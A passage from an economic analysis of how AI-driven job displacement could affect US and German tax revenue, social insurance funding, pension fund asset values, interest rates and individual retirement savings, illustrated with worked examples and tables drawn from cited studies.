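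Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that some existing wage income would also turn into capital income when workers lost their jobs, but they do not account for it. The omission matters little in their scenario. Labor income is about 58 percent of GDP, so losing 6 percent of workers at average pay would move about 3.5 percent of GDP from labor to capital. Taxing that income at 15 instead of 25.9 percent would reduce revenue by less than 0.4 percent of GDP a year, while taxes on the new capital income would raise more than 5 percent. Dynan and colleagues point out that the loss would be even smaller if displaced workers were mostly low-paid.

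The omission would matter much more if AI displaced most workers. At the same tax rates, moving all labor income to capital would reduce federal revenue by 6.3 percent of GDP a year, and output would have to grow by 42 percent to make up for it. With RAND's 10 percent displacement, 4.2 percent more output would be enough. So if AI is very productive, federal revenue could hold steady despite a good deal of displacement. "So-so" automation, which adds little output, would be a greater danger.

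These calculations also assume that AI generates taxable profits. Under Dynan and colleagues' assumptions, half of the new income faces a 28 percent rate because it comes from existing assets and unusually high profits. If competition removed those profits, the effective rate would fall toward 10 percent, and much of the benefit of AI would go to customers without appearing as income. The fourth scenario does not cover this case, which RAND finds very damaging.

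The last difference is that Price and Suresh examine only revenue. A government's debt can end up lower than projected even when its revenue falls relative to GDP, if its spending falls further, as seems to happen in the fourth scenario.

### Why the pension fund could still run dry

In that scenario, Social Security would be worse off even though the government had less debt than the CBO projects, because the payroll tax does not apply to the new capital income. With 6 percent fewer workers and no rise in wages, the program would collect about 6 percent less. If current revenue could otherwise cover 78 percent of retirement benefits, it would cover about 73 percent. Because the jobs disappear gradually over three decades, the retirement fund would still run out at roughly the time the Social Security Trustees expect, but the automatic cut in benefits would deepen in later years.

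This does not appear in the debt projections because the CBO assumes that Social Security will keep paying full benefits after its trust funds run out, with the Treasury borrowing to cover the shortfall, which the law does not allow. A debt ratio 49 points below the projection therefore does not indicate whether retirees will receive their full benefits.

Congress could address the problem by transferring money from the general budget, which would receive the extra tax on profits. In the $100,000 job example, the general budget gained $9,400 and Social Security lost $12,400, so transferring the gain could cover about three-quarters of that loss. But a transfer would weaken the link between a worker's contributions and benefits. Dynan and colleagues warn that replacing payroll taxes with general revenue on a large scale would undermine the idea that people have earned their benefits.

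### Yale: the cost of supporting displaced workers

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, expects AI to improve the federal budget by less than the growth rate alone would suggest. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects that year. With slow AI growth, revenue would hardly change. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that the rapid-growth scenario combines GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year with a falling labor share.

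The revenue boost from AI would be roughly half as large if more of the income went to owners of capital rather than workers, according to the Yale estimate reported in Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* Iselin told Axios that without substantial changes to capital taxation, the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table."

*AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) describes an earlier Yale study that adds the cost of helping people who lose their jobs. The study assumes that AI raises labor productivity growth to 2.5 percent a year, the median forecast of surveyed economists for 2025 to 2030. If spending did not change in response, this growth would slow and eventually reverse the rise in debt relative to GDP. The study then considers annual support of either $42,400 per displaced worker, the amount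 the government spends per retiree, or $5,500, the amount it spends per unemployed worker. In both cases, debt would be lower than without AI but would keep rising above its current level.

A revenue gain of $216 billion would pay for benefits for 5 million displaced workers at the retiree rate or 39 million at the unemployment rate. The fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues puts about 10 million people out of work, and paying them at the retiree rate would cost $430 billion a year. Bruenig may well be right that the government already has the means to pay them, but whether it could do so without new taxes depends on how generous the benefits are.

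AI could also affect the budget by lengthening lives. In a Brookings working paper, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity reduces annual US deficits from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP. Effects particular to AI could offset more than half of that reduction, leaving deficits above 4 percent. These include lower mortality, which increases the number of pensioners, and lower labor force participation, which puts more people on income support. The others are higher interest rates, lighter taxation of capital and a military AI race.

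### Countries where the profits go abroad

The American estimates may be too optimistic for most other rich countries, which have few large AI companies to tax. If a Spanish insurer replaces claims handlers with an AI service from a Californian company, Spain loses the income tax and social contributions on their wages, while much of the AI company's profit may be taxable only in the United States.

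Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate six scenarios for an average OECD country in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. Over ten years, total tax revenue stays roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions and falls by up to 15 percent under the least favorable. With support for displaced workers included, the net loss reaches 28 percent. They account for both profits that go abroad and gains that reach consumers as free services and never become taxable income. They stress that the results are not predictions and that some countries' tax systems may hold up well. Countries that tax consumption heavily would presumably lose less than those that rely on social contributions.

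Germany relies heavily on wage-based contributions to fund its social insurance. The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, expects the system's shortfall to widen as income moves from wages to capital. Küsters and Kullas, writing for the think tank, expect AI at first to take over individual tasks and slow hiring rather than cause mass layoffs. They think ordinary labor market statistics would largely miss these changes. They cite American data in which projected employment growth for newcomers to an occupation is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of additional exposure to AI. To detect such changes earlier, they propose that statisticians keep separate accounts for AI's effects on the economy.

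Kullas accepts the German pension commission's projections for the next few years but says that a reform without a mechanism for readjustment is "built on sand" once the wage share shifts. He identifies a real weakness but does not show how large the shift will be. If wages subject to contributions fell by 10 percent and spending stayed the same, the combined contribution rate for all branches of German social insurance would have to rise from 42.3 to 47 percent. Ageing alone is likely to raise the rate to almost 50 percent by 2040, and the same loss of wages would then push it above 55 percent.

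### Health insurance

More than half of German social contributions go to health, long-term care and unemployment insurance. Health insurance is in one respect more vulnerable to lost wages than pensions. A worker who earns less builds up a smaller pension, so the pension system eventually recovers some of its loss, but her medical care does not depend on her earnings. If she loses her job at 45, the health insurer collects much less from her for the rest of her life and must still cover the same treatment.

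Health costs partly follow wages because hospitals spend much of their money on staff, so slow wage growth would hold down spending as well as revenue. Job losses in other industries would not reduce health spending unless they also held down the pay of nurses and doctors. AI could make diagnosis and administration cheaper, but if it kept people alive longer, they would need care for more years.

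In the United States, where employers insure most working-age people, someone who loses a job often loses health insurance too. Dynan and colleagues expect that large job losses would put pressure on the government to expand public insurance. Part of the cost of health care would then move from companies to taxpayers just as revenue from wage taxes was falling.

Medicare's hospital insurance fund would lose more revenue than Social Security if very highly paid jobs disappeared, because the payroll tax that funds it has no earnings cap. If AI replaced an executive who earned $1 million, Social Security would lose $22,878 a year and the hospital fund at least $29,000.

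### Unemployment insurance

Job losses reduce the number of people paying into unemployment insurance and increase the number claiming it. If benefits equal half the average wage, the contribution rate needed to fund them is half the number of claimants divided by the number of people in work. That rate rises from 2.1 percent of wages when 4 percent of the workforce is on benefits to 5.6 percent when 10 percent is.

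Time limits keep the cost of unemployment benefits from growing indefinitely. American states generally pay about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Dynan and colleagues point out that people whose occupations have collapsed may need longer than that to retrain, but longer benefits also make finding work less urgent. They cite research in which unemployed people searched harder and accepted lower wages as their benefits neared an end. Other work they cite finds that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce. Jobs would be scarce after large-scale displacement, so a six-month limit would make little sense then.

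In Germany, unemployment insurance also delays the damage to the other branches. The employment agency pays pension and health contributions for people while they receive unemployment benefits, usually for a year, or up to two years if they are older. After that they can move to tax-funded basic support, which includes a health contribution but none for pensions. The pension system may therefore not lose all of a worker's contributions until a year or two after the job has gone.

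## What existing pension funds would be worth

A funded pension already owns assets, so it can keep paying when contributions fall. If AI moved income from wages to capital, the members would also own some of that capital. The claim that funded pensions would be safe rests on four premises:

1. Capital's share of national income rises.
2. The gains reach the assets that pension funds hold.
3. Asset prices do not already include those gains.
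4. Companies and governments honor the funds' claims, and new taxes do not take the gains away.

A fund could own a lot of capital and still do badly if any of these premises failed. Pension plans in OECD countries held $70.3 trillion at the end of 2025, 11.7 percent more than a year earlier, according to preliminary OECD figures in IPE, a pensions trade publication. Pension assets equal 173 percent of GDP in Switzerland, 165 percent in Canada, 163 percent in Australia and about 147 percent in the Netherlands (Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada's pension assets surge to 165% of GDP as global concentration deepens*). A 10 percent fall in asset values would cost savers in these countries about 15 to 17 percent of a year's GDP.

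### New companies and old shares

In the earlier worked example, GDP grows by 3 percent a year for 20 years while labor's share falls from 50 to 35 percent. Capital income then rises by 135 percent, or 4.4 percent a year. Some of that increase may not be profit, because capital's share of GDP includes the cost of replacing equipment, and AI chips become outdated within a few years.

The profits may also go to companies that pension funds do not yet own. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, call this displacement risk. In an earlier version, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, they model an economy in which new products compete with existing ones. Most of the profit from an invention goes to the founders of new firms, and nobody can buy a stake in a firm before its founder starts it. In the model, innovation makes older workers' skills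 less valuable and also cuts the profits of the companies they have invested in.

Even an index fund that holds shares in every listed company is not fully protected from this. Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of each company, and a new company lists that makes up 2 percent of the enlarged market. Without new money from its members, the fund has to sell some of its existing shares to buy shares in the new company, and it ends up with 0.98 percent of the market.

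*Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect over about half a century. Dividends per share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than total American dividends, largely because of new companies. The table applies that gap to the worked example, and also one twice as large in case AI speeds up the turnover of companies.

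| | Growth a year | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All capital income | 4.4% | +135% |
| Capital income per existing share, 2-point gap | 2.4% | +59% |
| Capital income per existing share, 4-point gap | 0.4% | +7% |
| GDP | 3.0% | +81% |
| Wage bill | 1.2% | +26% |

With the historical gap, existing shares do better than wages but worse than the economy as a whole. With the larger gap, they do worse than wages, even though capital takes a much bigger share of income.

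Shareholders have earned good returns despite this dilution, partly because investors require a higher return for bearing the risk of it. *Drifting apart* attributes about a third of the extra return that American shares earned over safe assets between 1966 and 2012 to compensation for displacement risk. But that is an average over a period without a shock as large as the one considered here.

Displacement is easier to see in individual companies. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) compares the technologies that US listed companies used or sold with other firms' recent patents. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure to those inventions had profit growth about 11 percent lower after one year and 29 percent lower after five. Industries with more displacement had wider gaps between winners and losers but no clear difference in average productivity.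 An index fund would own both winners and losers, if the winners were listed. The data run from 1997 to 2019, so they cover little of the current AI boom.

There is some evidence that AI is having this effect. Shares in companies whose products were easy to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of an AI product called Cowork Plugins, according to research by Green, Li and Papanikolaou cited in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026).

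### Gains outside the stock market

Founders, early investors and employees own much of the value of young AI companies before the public can buy in. If a company grows from $1 billion to $500 billion before it lists, an index fund buys its shares at the $500 billion valuation and profits only from later growth.

Pension funds can invest earlier through private equity funds, but they may miss the few most successful companies. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025) models an economy in which a handful of new firms receive most of the rewards from innovation and each private equity fund owns only some of the candidates. The paper also shows that between 2003 and 2018, US public pension plans' returns on alternative assets such as private equity varied far more from plan to plan than their returns on listed shares. A teachers' fund in one state could therefore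 profit greatly from AI while a similar fund in a neighboring state gained almost nothing.

Gârleanu and Panageas expect real estate and commodities to offer better protection, because new companies need them as much as old ones do. In their model, investors accept lower average returns in exchange for that protection. The argument is stronger for some properties than others. A site with a large power connection might gain from AI, while an office building could lose its tenants if AI replaced their workers.

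Competition could also prevent any shareholder from receiving the gains, as in RAND's scenarios where rival suppliers sell AI at cost. Pension savers would still benefit from lower prices. If prices fell by 20 percent, a fund of $200,000 would buy what $250,000 buys now. But central banks try to prevent general falls in prices, and the companies the fund invests in might earn less as prices dropped.

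### Gains that investors have already paid for

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $3 next year. A standard formula gives its price:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (return investors require − growth rate of dividends)

If investors require a 7 percent annual return and expect a share's $3 dividend to grow by 4 percent a year, the share is worth 3 ÷ (0.07 − 0.04), or $100. If they come to expect growth of 5 percent because of AI, it is worth $150. People who already own the share gain $50 at once. Someone who buys at $150 earns only 7 percent a year if the faster growth arrives, and loses a third of the money if investors go back to expecting 4 percent.

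Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money on it. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002 and did not pass its old peak until 2015, although by then the internet had changed the economy about as much as enthusiasts had predicted.

AI has already produced large gains for some shareholders. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to more than 400 AI models. It measures US companies' exposure to AI by how much their share prices rose in weeks when AI use grew quickly. From January 2024 to April 2026, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.6 percentage points a week more than those in the least exposed fifth, or about 31 points a year before compounding. The gap remained after adjustment for the general rise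 in technology shares.

These returns are a poor guide to what a pension fund will earn from now on. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski caution that the returns cover an early, fast-moving phase and may partly reflect investors changing their minds about which companies AI will help. Such a change raises prices only once. The gains were also mostly in the United States. The same comparison gave only 0.1 points a week across other developed markets and no statistically significant difference in emerging ones, so a pension fund outside the United States that invested mainly at home may have missed most of the gains.

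### How much a fall in AI shares would cost

Pension providers in OECD countries earned an average of 9.1 percent before inflation in 2024, and the plans most heavily invested in shares generally had some of the strongest gains, according to the OECD's *Pension Markets in Focus 2025* (2025). Funds with many shares did well again in 2025, while those with many long-term bonds did poorly.

A fund's exposure to AI companies depends on how much it holds in shares and in which markets. Swiss pension funds hold 31.4 percent of their assets in shares, with 10.5 percent in Swiss companies and 20.9 percent in global ones, according to the consultancy PPCmetrics, cited by IPE. PPCmetrics considers the funds' heavy holdings of Swiss shares and property a greater concentration risk than the American boom. The five largest Swiss companies, including Nestlé, Roche and Novartis, make up 4.8 percent of the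 average fund.

The table shows what a crash could cost a fund if AI companies made up 30 percent of its global shares, a figure assumed for illustration. The second and third funds hold only global shares.

| Fund | AI shares as part of all assets | Loss if AI shares halve | Loss if other shares also fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Swiss fund | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| Fund with half its assets in shares | 15% | 8% | 15% |
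| Fund with 90% of its assets in shares | 27% | 14% | 26% |

A crash confined to AI companies would be manageable for most funds. The danger is greater if other shares fall too, which is likely if AI investment has been supporting the wider economy. Savers in defined contribution plans would bear the loss themselves, and these plans hold a growing part of pension assets, according to the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global top 300 pension funds* (2026). Someone about to retire might have to sell before prices recovered, while a 30-year-old could wait.

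Funds that try to avoid the risk may earn less while the boom lasts. John Graham, who runs the fund that invests for the Canada Pension Plan, said it was "knowingly underweight" in AI among its American shares because the market had become so concentrated, according to JBizNews' *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising*. He called the decision "super painful" because prices had kept rising.

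### Higher interest rates

If AI makes the economy grow faster, interest rates will probably rise, which lowers the price of existing bonds. Dynan and colleagues explain that the CBO expects rates to rise by roughly as much as annual productivity growth. They note that the effect could be smaller if AI attracted foreign money to the United States, or larger if companies kept borrowing to build computing capacity and power plants.

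In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI raises the return on all capital, and most of all on AI capital, so companies shift investment away from ordinary buildings and machines. But ageing lowers returns, because longer lives lead people to save more for retirement.

Consider a 30-year bond that pays $4 a year and returns $100 at the end. When the market interest rate is 4 percent, it is worth $100. If the rate rises to 6 percent, buyers can get $6 a year from a new bond, so they will pay less for the old one:

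- Value of 30 yearly payments of $4: $55.06
- Value of $100 in 30 years: 100 ÷ 1.06³⁰ = $17.41
- Price: $72.47

The owner loses more than 27 percent. A 10-year bond with the same yearly payment would lose about 15 percent, because its owner gets the money back sooner. By the CBO's rule of thumb, a 2-point rise in interest rates would require annual productivity growth to increase by 2 points, twice the increase in Dynan and colleagues' fastest scenario.

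The loss matters most to people who have to sell soon. A bond's owner still receives every promised payment and can reinvest the money at 6 percent. After about 17 years, she would have as much money as if rates had never changed, and more after that. Young savers gain from the start, since most of their contributions will buy assets at the lower prices.

Shares can suffer as well. In the earlier example, a share with a $3 dividend was worth $100 when investors required 7 percent and expected growth of 4 percent. If they require 9 percent, the price depends on how much of the economy's faster growth reaches existing companies:

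| Expected dividend growth | Price of the share |
|---|---|
| 4% (none of the faster growth) | $60 |
| 5% (half of it) | $75 |
| 6% (all of it) | $100 |

An AI boom could make new investments very profitable and leave old shares worth less than before. For that to happen, interest rates would have to reflect the growth of the whole economy while new companies took much of the profit.

### Defined benefit plans

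Higher interest rates can make a defined benefit plan safer even as its assets lose value, because they also reduce the amount the plan needs to hold today. Suppose a plan has to pay $180 million in 15 years. At an interest rate of 4 percent it needs $100 million now, and at 6 percent it needs $75 million. The same principle applies to a real plan, which pays pensions over many years.

If the plan has $90 million, half in the 30-year bonds described above and half in shares, it starts with 90 percent of what it needs. The table shows its position after a 2-point rise in rates.

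| What happens | Assets ($ million) | Needed ($ million) | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares keep their value | 77.6 | 75.1 | 103% |
| Shares fall by 30% | 64.1 | 75.1 | 85% |
| Shares keep their value, but inflation caused the rise and pensions follow prices | 77.6 | 100 | 78% |

In the first case the plan loses $12 million and ends up fully funded. Its funding gets worse only if shares drop by more than about 22 percent. The last row shows that the cause of the rise in rates matters, because inflation lowers the price of ordinary bonds but raises the pensions the plan must pay. An AI boom would more likely raise rates through faster real growth, which would help plans of this kind.

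A defined contribution saver with the same assets would lose 14 percent of her balance, but she would have some protection if she used the rest to buy a guaranteed income. At a 4 percent interest rate, $100,000 buys about $7,360 a year for 20 years, while at 6 percent the remaining $86,000 buys about $7,500.

A sudden rise in long-term interest rates can still harm a well-funded plan. By September 2022, many British plans had used borrowed money and derivatives to match their assets to the pensions they would have to pay. When rates jumped within days, lenders demanded cash. The plans sold government bonds to raise the cash, which pushed rates higher, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop the spiral.

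### Taxes and broken promises

Higher taxes on capital could take back much of what pension funds gained. Governments usually tax pension funds' investment returns lightly or not at all, but the companies the funds invest in pay corporate tax first. If Congress doubled the US corporate tax rate from 21 to 42 percent, roughly what RAND thinks it would take to tax capital as heavily as labor, shareholders would keep $58 of every $100 of profit instead of $79, or 27 percent less. If investors had not expected the increase, American share prices could fall by a similar percentage.

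American retirees might get some of the tax back if Congress spent the revenue on Social Security. A Dutch nurse whose pension fund owned the same shares would bear the tax but get none of the spending. Countries that save heavily through foreign shares would therefore depend on how other governments taxed AI.

Members of a defined benefit plan also rely on the employer to cover any shortfall. If AI ruined the employer's business, the plan might lose that support just when it needed it. The Thinking Ahead Institute reports that some mature private plans are passing their obligations to insurance companies. Their members then depend on the insurer staying solvent rather than on a single employer.

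### Combining wages and capital

Robert Merton (1983), in *On the Role of Social Security*, argued that public pensions paid out of wages can complement private savings, because the two carry different risks. A young worker's main asset is her future pay, which she cannot sell, and she usually owns few shares, so she is too exposed to a fall in wages. A retiree has no future pay but may own shares, which leaves him too exposed to a fall in profits.

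If people could sell part of their future wages, the young would sell some to the old and buy stocks with the money. No such market exists, but a payroll tax that funds pensions partly substitutes for it by giving retirees a portion of current wages. Retirees therefore gain when labor's share of income rises and lose when it falls.

Linking a pension to both wages and capital income spreads the risk, as the worked example shows. In it, GDP again grows by 81 percent over 20 years. One pension rises with the wage bill, another rises with capital income, and the third is half of each.

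| Labor share after 20 years | Wage-based pension | Capital-based pension | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 35% | +26% | +135% | +81% |
| Stays at 50% | +81% | +81% | +81% |
| Rises from 50% to 65% | +135% | +26% | +81% |

The mixed pension keeps up with the economy in every case, so nobody has to predict how AI will change the labor share. This is a strong argument against replacing public pensions entirely with funded ones, but it depends on the funded half receiving its full share of capital income. If new companies took 2 percentage points of growth a year, the mixed pension in the first row would rise by only 43 percent.

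Merton's public pension also differs from most real ones in that it pays out exactly what the wage tax brings in, like the wage-bill rule described earlier. US Social Security, by contrast, pays fixed benefits until its reserves run out. Merton thought this difference would matter less over time, because Congress tends to change both taxes and benefits when money runs short.

The model is also too simple to set an actual tax rate, and Merton presented it as a source of qualitative insight. If capital receives a third of income on average, its formula gives a wage tax of about 65 percent, partly because people in the model are retired for as long as they work. It covers changes in overall wages but not the risk that one worker loses her job while others keep theirs. Merton also assumed that people had private savings, and wrote that a public pension meant to replace those savings should be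 partly funded, so that retirees would also share in the returns on capital.

### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

A worker who fears losing income to AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models how much investors would pay for such protection. Chen gave AI agents an outline and a set of tests, and the agents wrote most of the paper.

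In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. When it happens, total output rises by 50 percent, but the typical household's share of consumption halves, which leaves it 25 percent poorer. AI companies' share of all dividends grows from 15 to 32 percent. Their dividends therefore rise to 3.2 times the previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by 20 percent.

Suppose such an event cut a worker's annual pay from $60,000 to $45,000, and share prices rose in line with dividends. If she had $100,000 in a fund that owned the whole market, she would gain $50,000, enough to replace a little over three years of lost pay. If she had it all in AI shares, she would gain $220,000, enough to replace nearly 15 years of lost pay.

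The protection is expensive because other investors want it too. In the model, if the chance of such a leap is 1 percent a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. The worker's $100,000 would bring in about $3,800 a year from AI shares, compared with $7,500 from other shares. She would give up the difference every year until the leap happened, if it ever did.

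Chen's model also assumes that AI profits rise when wages fall. A little evidence supports such a link. Borri and colleagues found that companies whose share prices rose most with the use of AI agents later advertised fewer jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure went with 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months. The fall was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not drop.

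If AI became cheap enough to replace workers but competition left its suppliers with little profit, workers who had bought AI shares would lose both their pay and much of their savings. Even if AI profits rose, many of the gains would go to owners of private companies and founders of companies that do not exist yet. Chen concludes that listed shares can provide only partial protection and that government transfers could do more if output grew enough.

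The benefit also depends on how much a person has already saved. A 25-year-old who lost the same pay but had only $5,000 saved would gain $2,500 from the market fund, enough to replace two months of the loss. Even if all $5,000 were in AI shares, she would gain $11,000, enough to replace less than nine months of the loss.

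## Building retirement savings without steady wages

Most people save for retirement a little at a time out of their pay. Someone who loses that pay to AI can't buy more assets, even if the ones they already own do well. The damage depends heavily on age, because the earliest contributions have the most time to grow.

### When contributions stop

Suppose a worker pays $5,000 into a retirement account at the end of every year from age 25 to 65, and the account earns 5 percent a year after inflation. Her final balance is:

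$5,000 × (1.05⁴⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.05 = $604,000

If she instead loses her job at 45 and never contributes again, she has $165,000, which grows to $439,000 if she leaves it untouched for 20 years. She ends up with 73 percent of the full balance after making half of the contributions.

| Ages at which she contributes | Balance at 65 | Share of the full balance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 65 | $604,000 | 100% |
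| 25 to 45 | $439,000 | 73% |
| 35 to 65 | $332,000 | 55% |
| 25 to 30 | $152,000 | 25% |
| Never | $0 | 0% |

Finding her first job ten years late cuts her retirement balance by 45 percent, while a ten-year gap between 45 and 55 would cut it by 17 percent. This is worrying because AI's early effects on employment seem strongest among young people.

Assuming level contributions slightly overstates the value of the early years, since most people earn more as they get older. If a worker's contributions rose by 1.5 percent a year, she would have 66 percent of the full balance after losing her job at 45 and 21 percent after losing it at 30.

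The bigger uncertainty is whether an unemployed person can avoid withdrawing the money before retirement. If the 45-year-old took out $20,000 a year for five years to live on, the $100,000 in withdrawals would reduce her savings at 65 by $230,000, from $439,000 to $209,000, before any tax or penalty for early withdrawal.

If AI ended everyone's career in the same year, a 65-year-old would already have a full balance, a 45-year-old's savings would grow to most of one by retirement, and a 20-year-old who had never worked would have nothing. Higher investment returns would widen these gaps. If AI raised returns from 5 to 8 percent from that year on, the 45-year-old would end up with $771,000, more than she had expected from a full career. A 30-year-old would end up with $408,000, and the 20-year-old would still have nothing.

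### Who has retirement savings now

Many American families would enter a period of rapid labor displacement with little or no retirement savings. *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans* (Revell, 2026) cites Federal Reserve survey figures showing that 54.9 percent of families had a 401(k) or an individual retirement account in 2025, which leaves about 45 percent with neither. The median value among families with accounts was $106,000, up 11 percent from 2022, so roughly 27 percent of all families had more than that in these accounts.

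About 70 percent of families aged 45 to 64 participate in a retirement plan, according to *65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan, Up From 64.4%* (Beren, 2026), which uses a broader definition of a plan. But only 35 percent of Americans who had not yet retired thought their savings were on track, down from 40 percent in 2021, according to Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025*.

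The US Government Accountability Office found that in 2019 about one in ten low-income households approaching retirement had any money in a retirement account, compared with about nine in ten high-income households. If Edlich and Slok are right that AI has so far reduced pay most in the bottom quarter of the wage distribution, the workers losing income often have no savings through which to benefit from higher profits.

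Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group, thanks partly to the stock market (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026). Their median net worth rose by 37 percent in three years, while that of the youngest families fell by 23 percent (EconoTimes, *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%*, 2026). These figures show how unevenly a stock market boom can affect people of different ages, but they include homes and businesses as well as retirement accounts, and they don't show that AI caused the change.

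### How better machines could make later generations poorer

In several economists' models, automation lowers young people's wages, so they save less. The next generation then inherits less capital, which lowers its own wages and saving. These are overlapping-generations models, like the Spanish and Japanese ones described earlier, and their central assumption is that people pay for new investment out of what they earn when young.

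*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models an economy in which young people do unskilled work and save half of their wages. They invest the savings in machines and in their own skills, and live on the returns from both when they are older. Machines can do everything unskilled workers do, but they make skilled workers more productive. Sachs and Kotlikoff then suppose that machines suddenly become ten times as efficient.

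People who are already old when the machines improve see their lifetime welfare almost double, because they own the machines and the skills. Every later generation is worse off than if the machines had never improved. The table compares the economy before the change with the one it settles into, using consumption figures calculated from the paper's results.

| | Before | Long run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
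| Total output | 18.1 | 22.7 | +25% |
| Wage when young | 5.1 | 2.0 | −60% |
| Consumption when young | 2.6 | 1.0 | −60% |
| Consumption when old | 13.0 | 20.6 | +59% |
| Lifetime welfare | 5.8 | 4.6 | −20% |

The fourth row matters most for pensions. Later generations save much less, but each dollar saved earns so much more that they consume more in old age than people did before. They are worse off only in youth. The model is therefore weaker evidence of future old-age poverty than its title suggests, especially because part of these generations' later income is pay for skilled work.

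*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) studies a different kind of technology, software that lasts. Programmers' pay rises at first because their code will stay useful for longer. Eventually there is so much old code that employers need few new programmers, and pay falls. In one simulation from the 2018 revision of the paper, the first generation of young workers gains 14.2 percent in lifetime welfare. In the long run, wages are 24.8 percent lower, national income is 4.2 percent lower and newborn generations are 16.5 percent worse off. Interest rates more than double, which by the model's equations again raises consumption in old age, here by roughly a quarter.

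Both results about old age assume that people keep saving the same fraction of a smaller wage. But someone whose pay has dropped by 60 percent may need all of it for rent and food, and so have nothing to invest at high returns. The models also assume that everyone has a job when young, so they leave out the person in the first example who never finds one and also has nothing to invest.

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020) show in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* how automation can stop economic growth. In their basic model, a robot is a perfect substitute for a worker, and investors buy robots until robots and ordinary machines earn the same return. This fixes the ratio of ordinary machines to workers and robots combined, which in turn fixes the wage. Because each generation saves a fixed fraction of that wage, it can pay for only a fixed amount of capital per worker.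 Income per person then stagnates, even though the technology would allow endless growth if people also saved out of profits.

The stagnation persists when Gasteiger and Prettner add a second working period, ordinary bequests or robots that are imperfect substitutes for people. Growth can continue if parents leave money because they care about their descendants' welfare, but with standard parameters this requires parents to value their children's welfare above their own. Gasteiger and Prettner argue that assumptions about saving can determine a model's conclusion about automation, and that which assumptions fit the real economy is an empirical question. They stress that they are not predicting stagnation.

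### What reverses the result

A high saving rate can keep labor-replacing software from leaving later generations worse off. In one simulation by Benzell and colleagues, young people save 20 percent of their income and later generations lose. When young people save 85 percent instead, national income ends up 16.8 percent higher and later generations are better off, although wages are still slightly lower. No country's workers save close to that much, but the comparison shows that the harm comes from a shortage of capital as well as from the software.

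The outcome also depends on how easily machines replace people. In Sachs and Kotlikoff, better machines lower unskilled wages only if they are close enough substitutes for unskilled workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* finds that AI raises wages unless it can replace labor far more easily than most empirical estimates suggest. But those estimates mostly describe earlier technologies, and a system that could do a whole job might be a much closer substitute for a worker than an industrial robot is.

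*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that, in some versions of its model, small advances in robots leave later generations worse off, while large ones make them better off.

Governments can also help young people save by giving them income from capital. In one version of Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old when productivity jumps. It keeps the machines in use and pays the returns to each new generation of young people, who save part of the money. The old still gain a great deal, and later generations end up almost three times as well off as before the machines improved. These figures come from a very simple model, but the mechanism doesn't require wages to recover.

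Retirement saving may have weaknesses beyond its dependence on wages. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models people who save out of both wages and returns on capital, and finds that automation can still reduce consumption and the capital stock. This happens when automation hits low-skilled workers hard, makes retraining less successful, makes existing equipment obsolete, and sends most of its profits to a few owners. Consumption and capital rise when productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete, and ownership is wider.

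Bayraktar calls the bad case a stress test, and some of its assumptions are severe. Companies in that case choose roughly half of the maximum level of automation, at which equipment wears out or becomes obsolete about three times as fast as it would without automation. A rough comparison with US data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two cases, so fairly small changes in the assumptions could determine whether households gain or lose.

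### Automation that no longer needs workers' savings

Companies and wealthy owners also save, and they could keep paying for automation after workers stop contributing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026) works out when this would be possible. It defines "breakaway" as the point where savings from the income earned by AI and other capital cover all the investment needed to maintain the machines and continue automating.

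Suppose an economy produces 100 and needs to invest 20 to continue automating. Workers earn 55 and save 4 percent, or 2.2. Owners earn 45 and save 40 percent, or 18. The owners' savings are 2 short of the investment needed, so automation still depends on workers' savings. If wages then fall to 45 and owners' income rises to 55, the owners save 22 and can fund the whole investment themselves.

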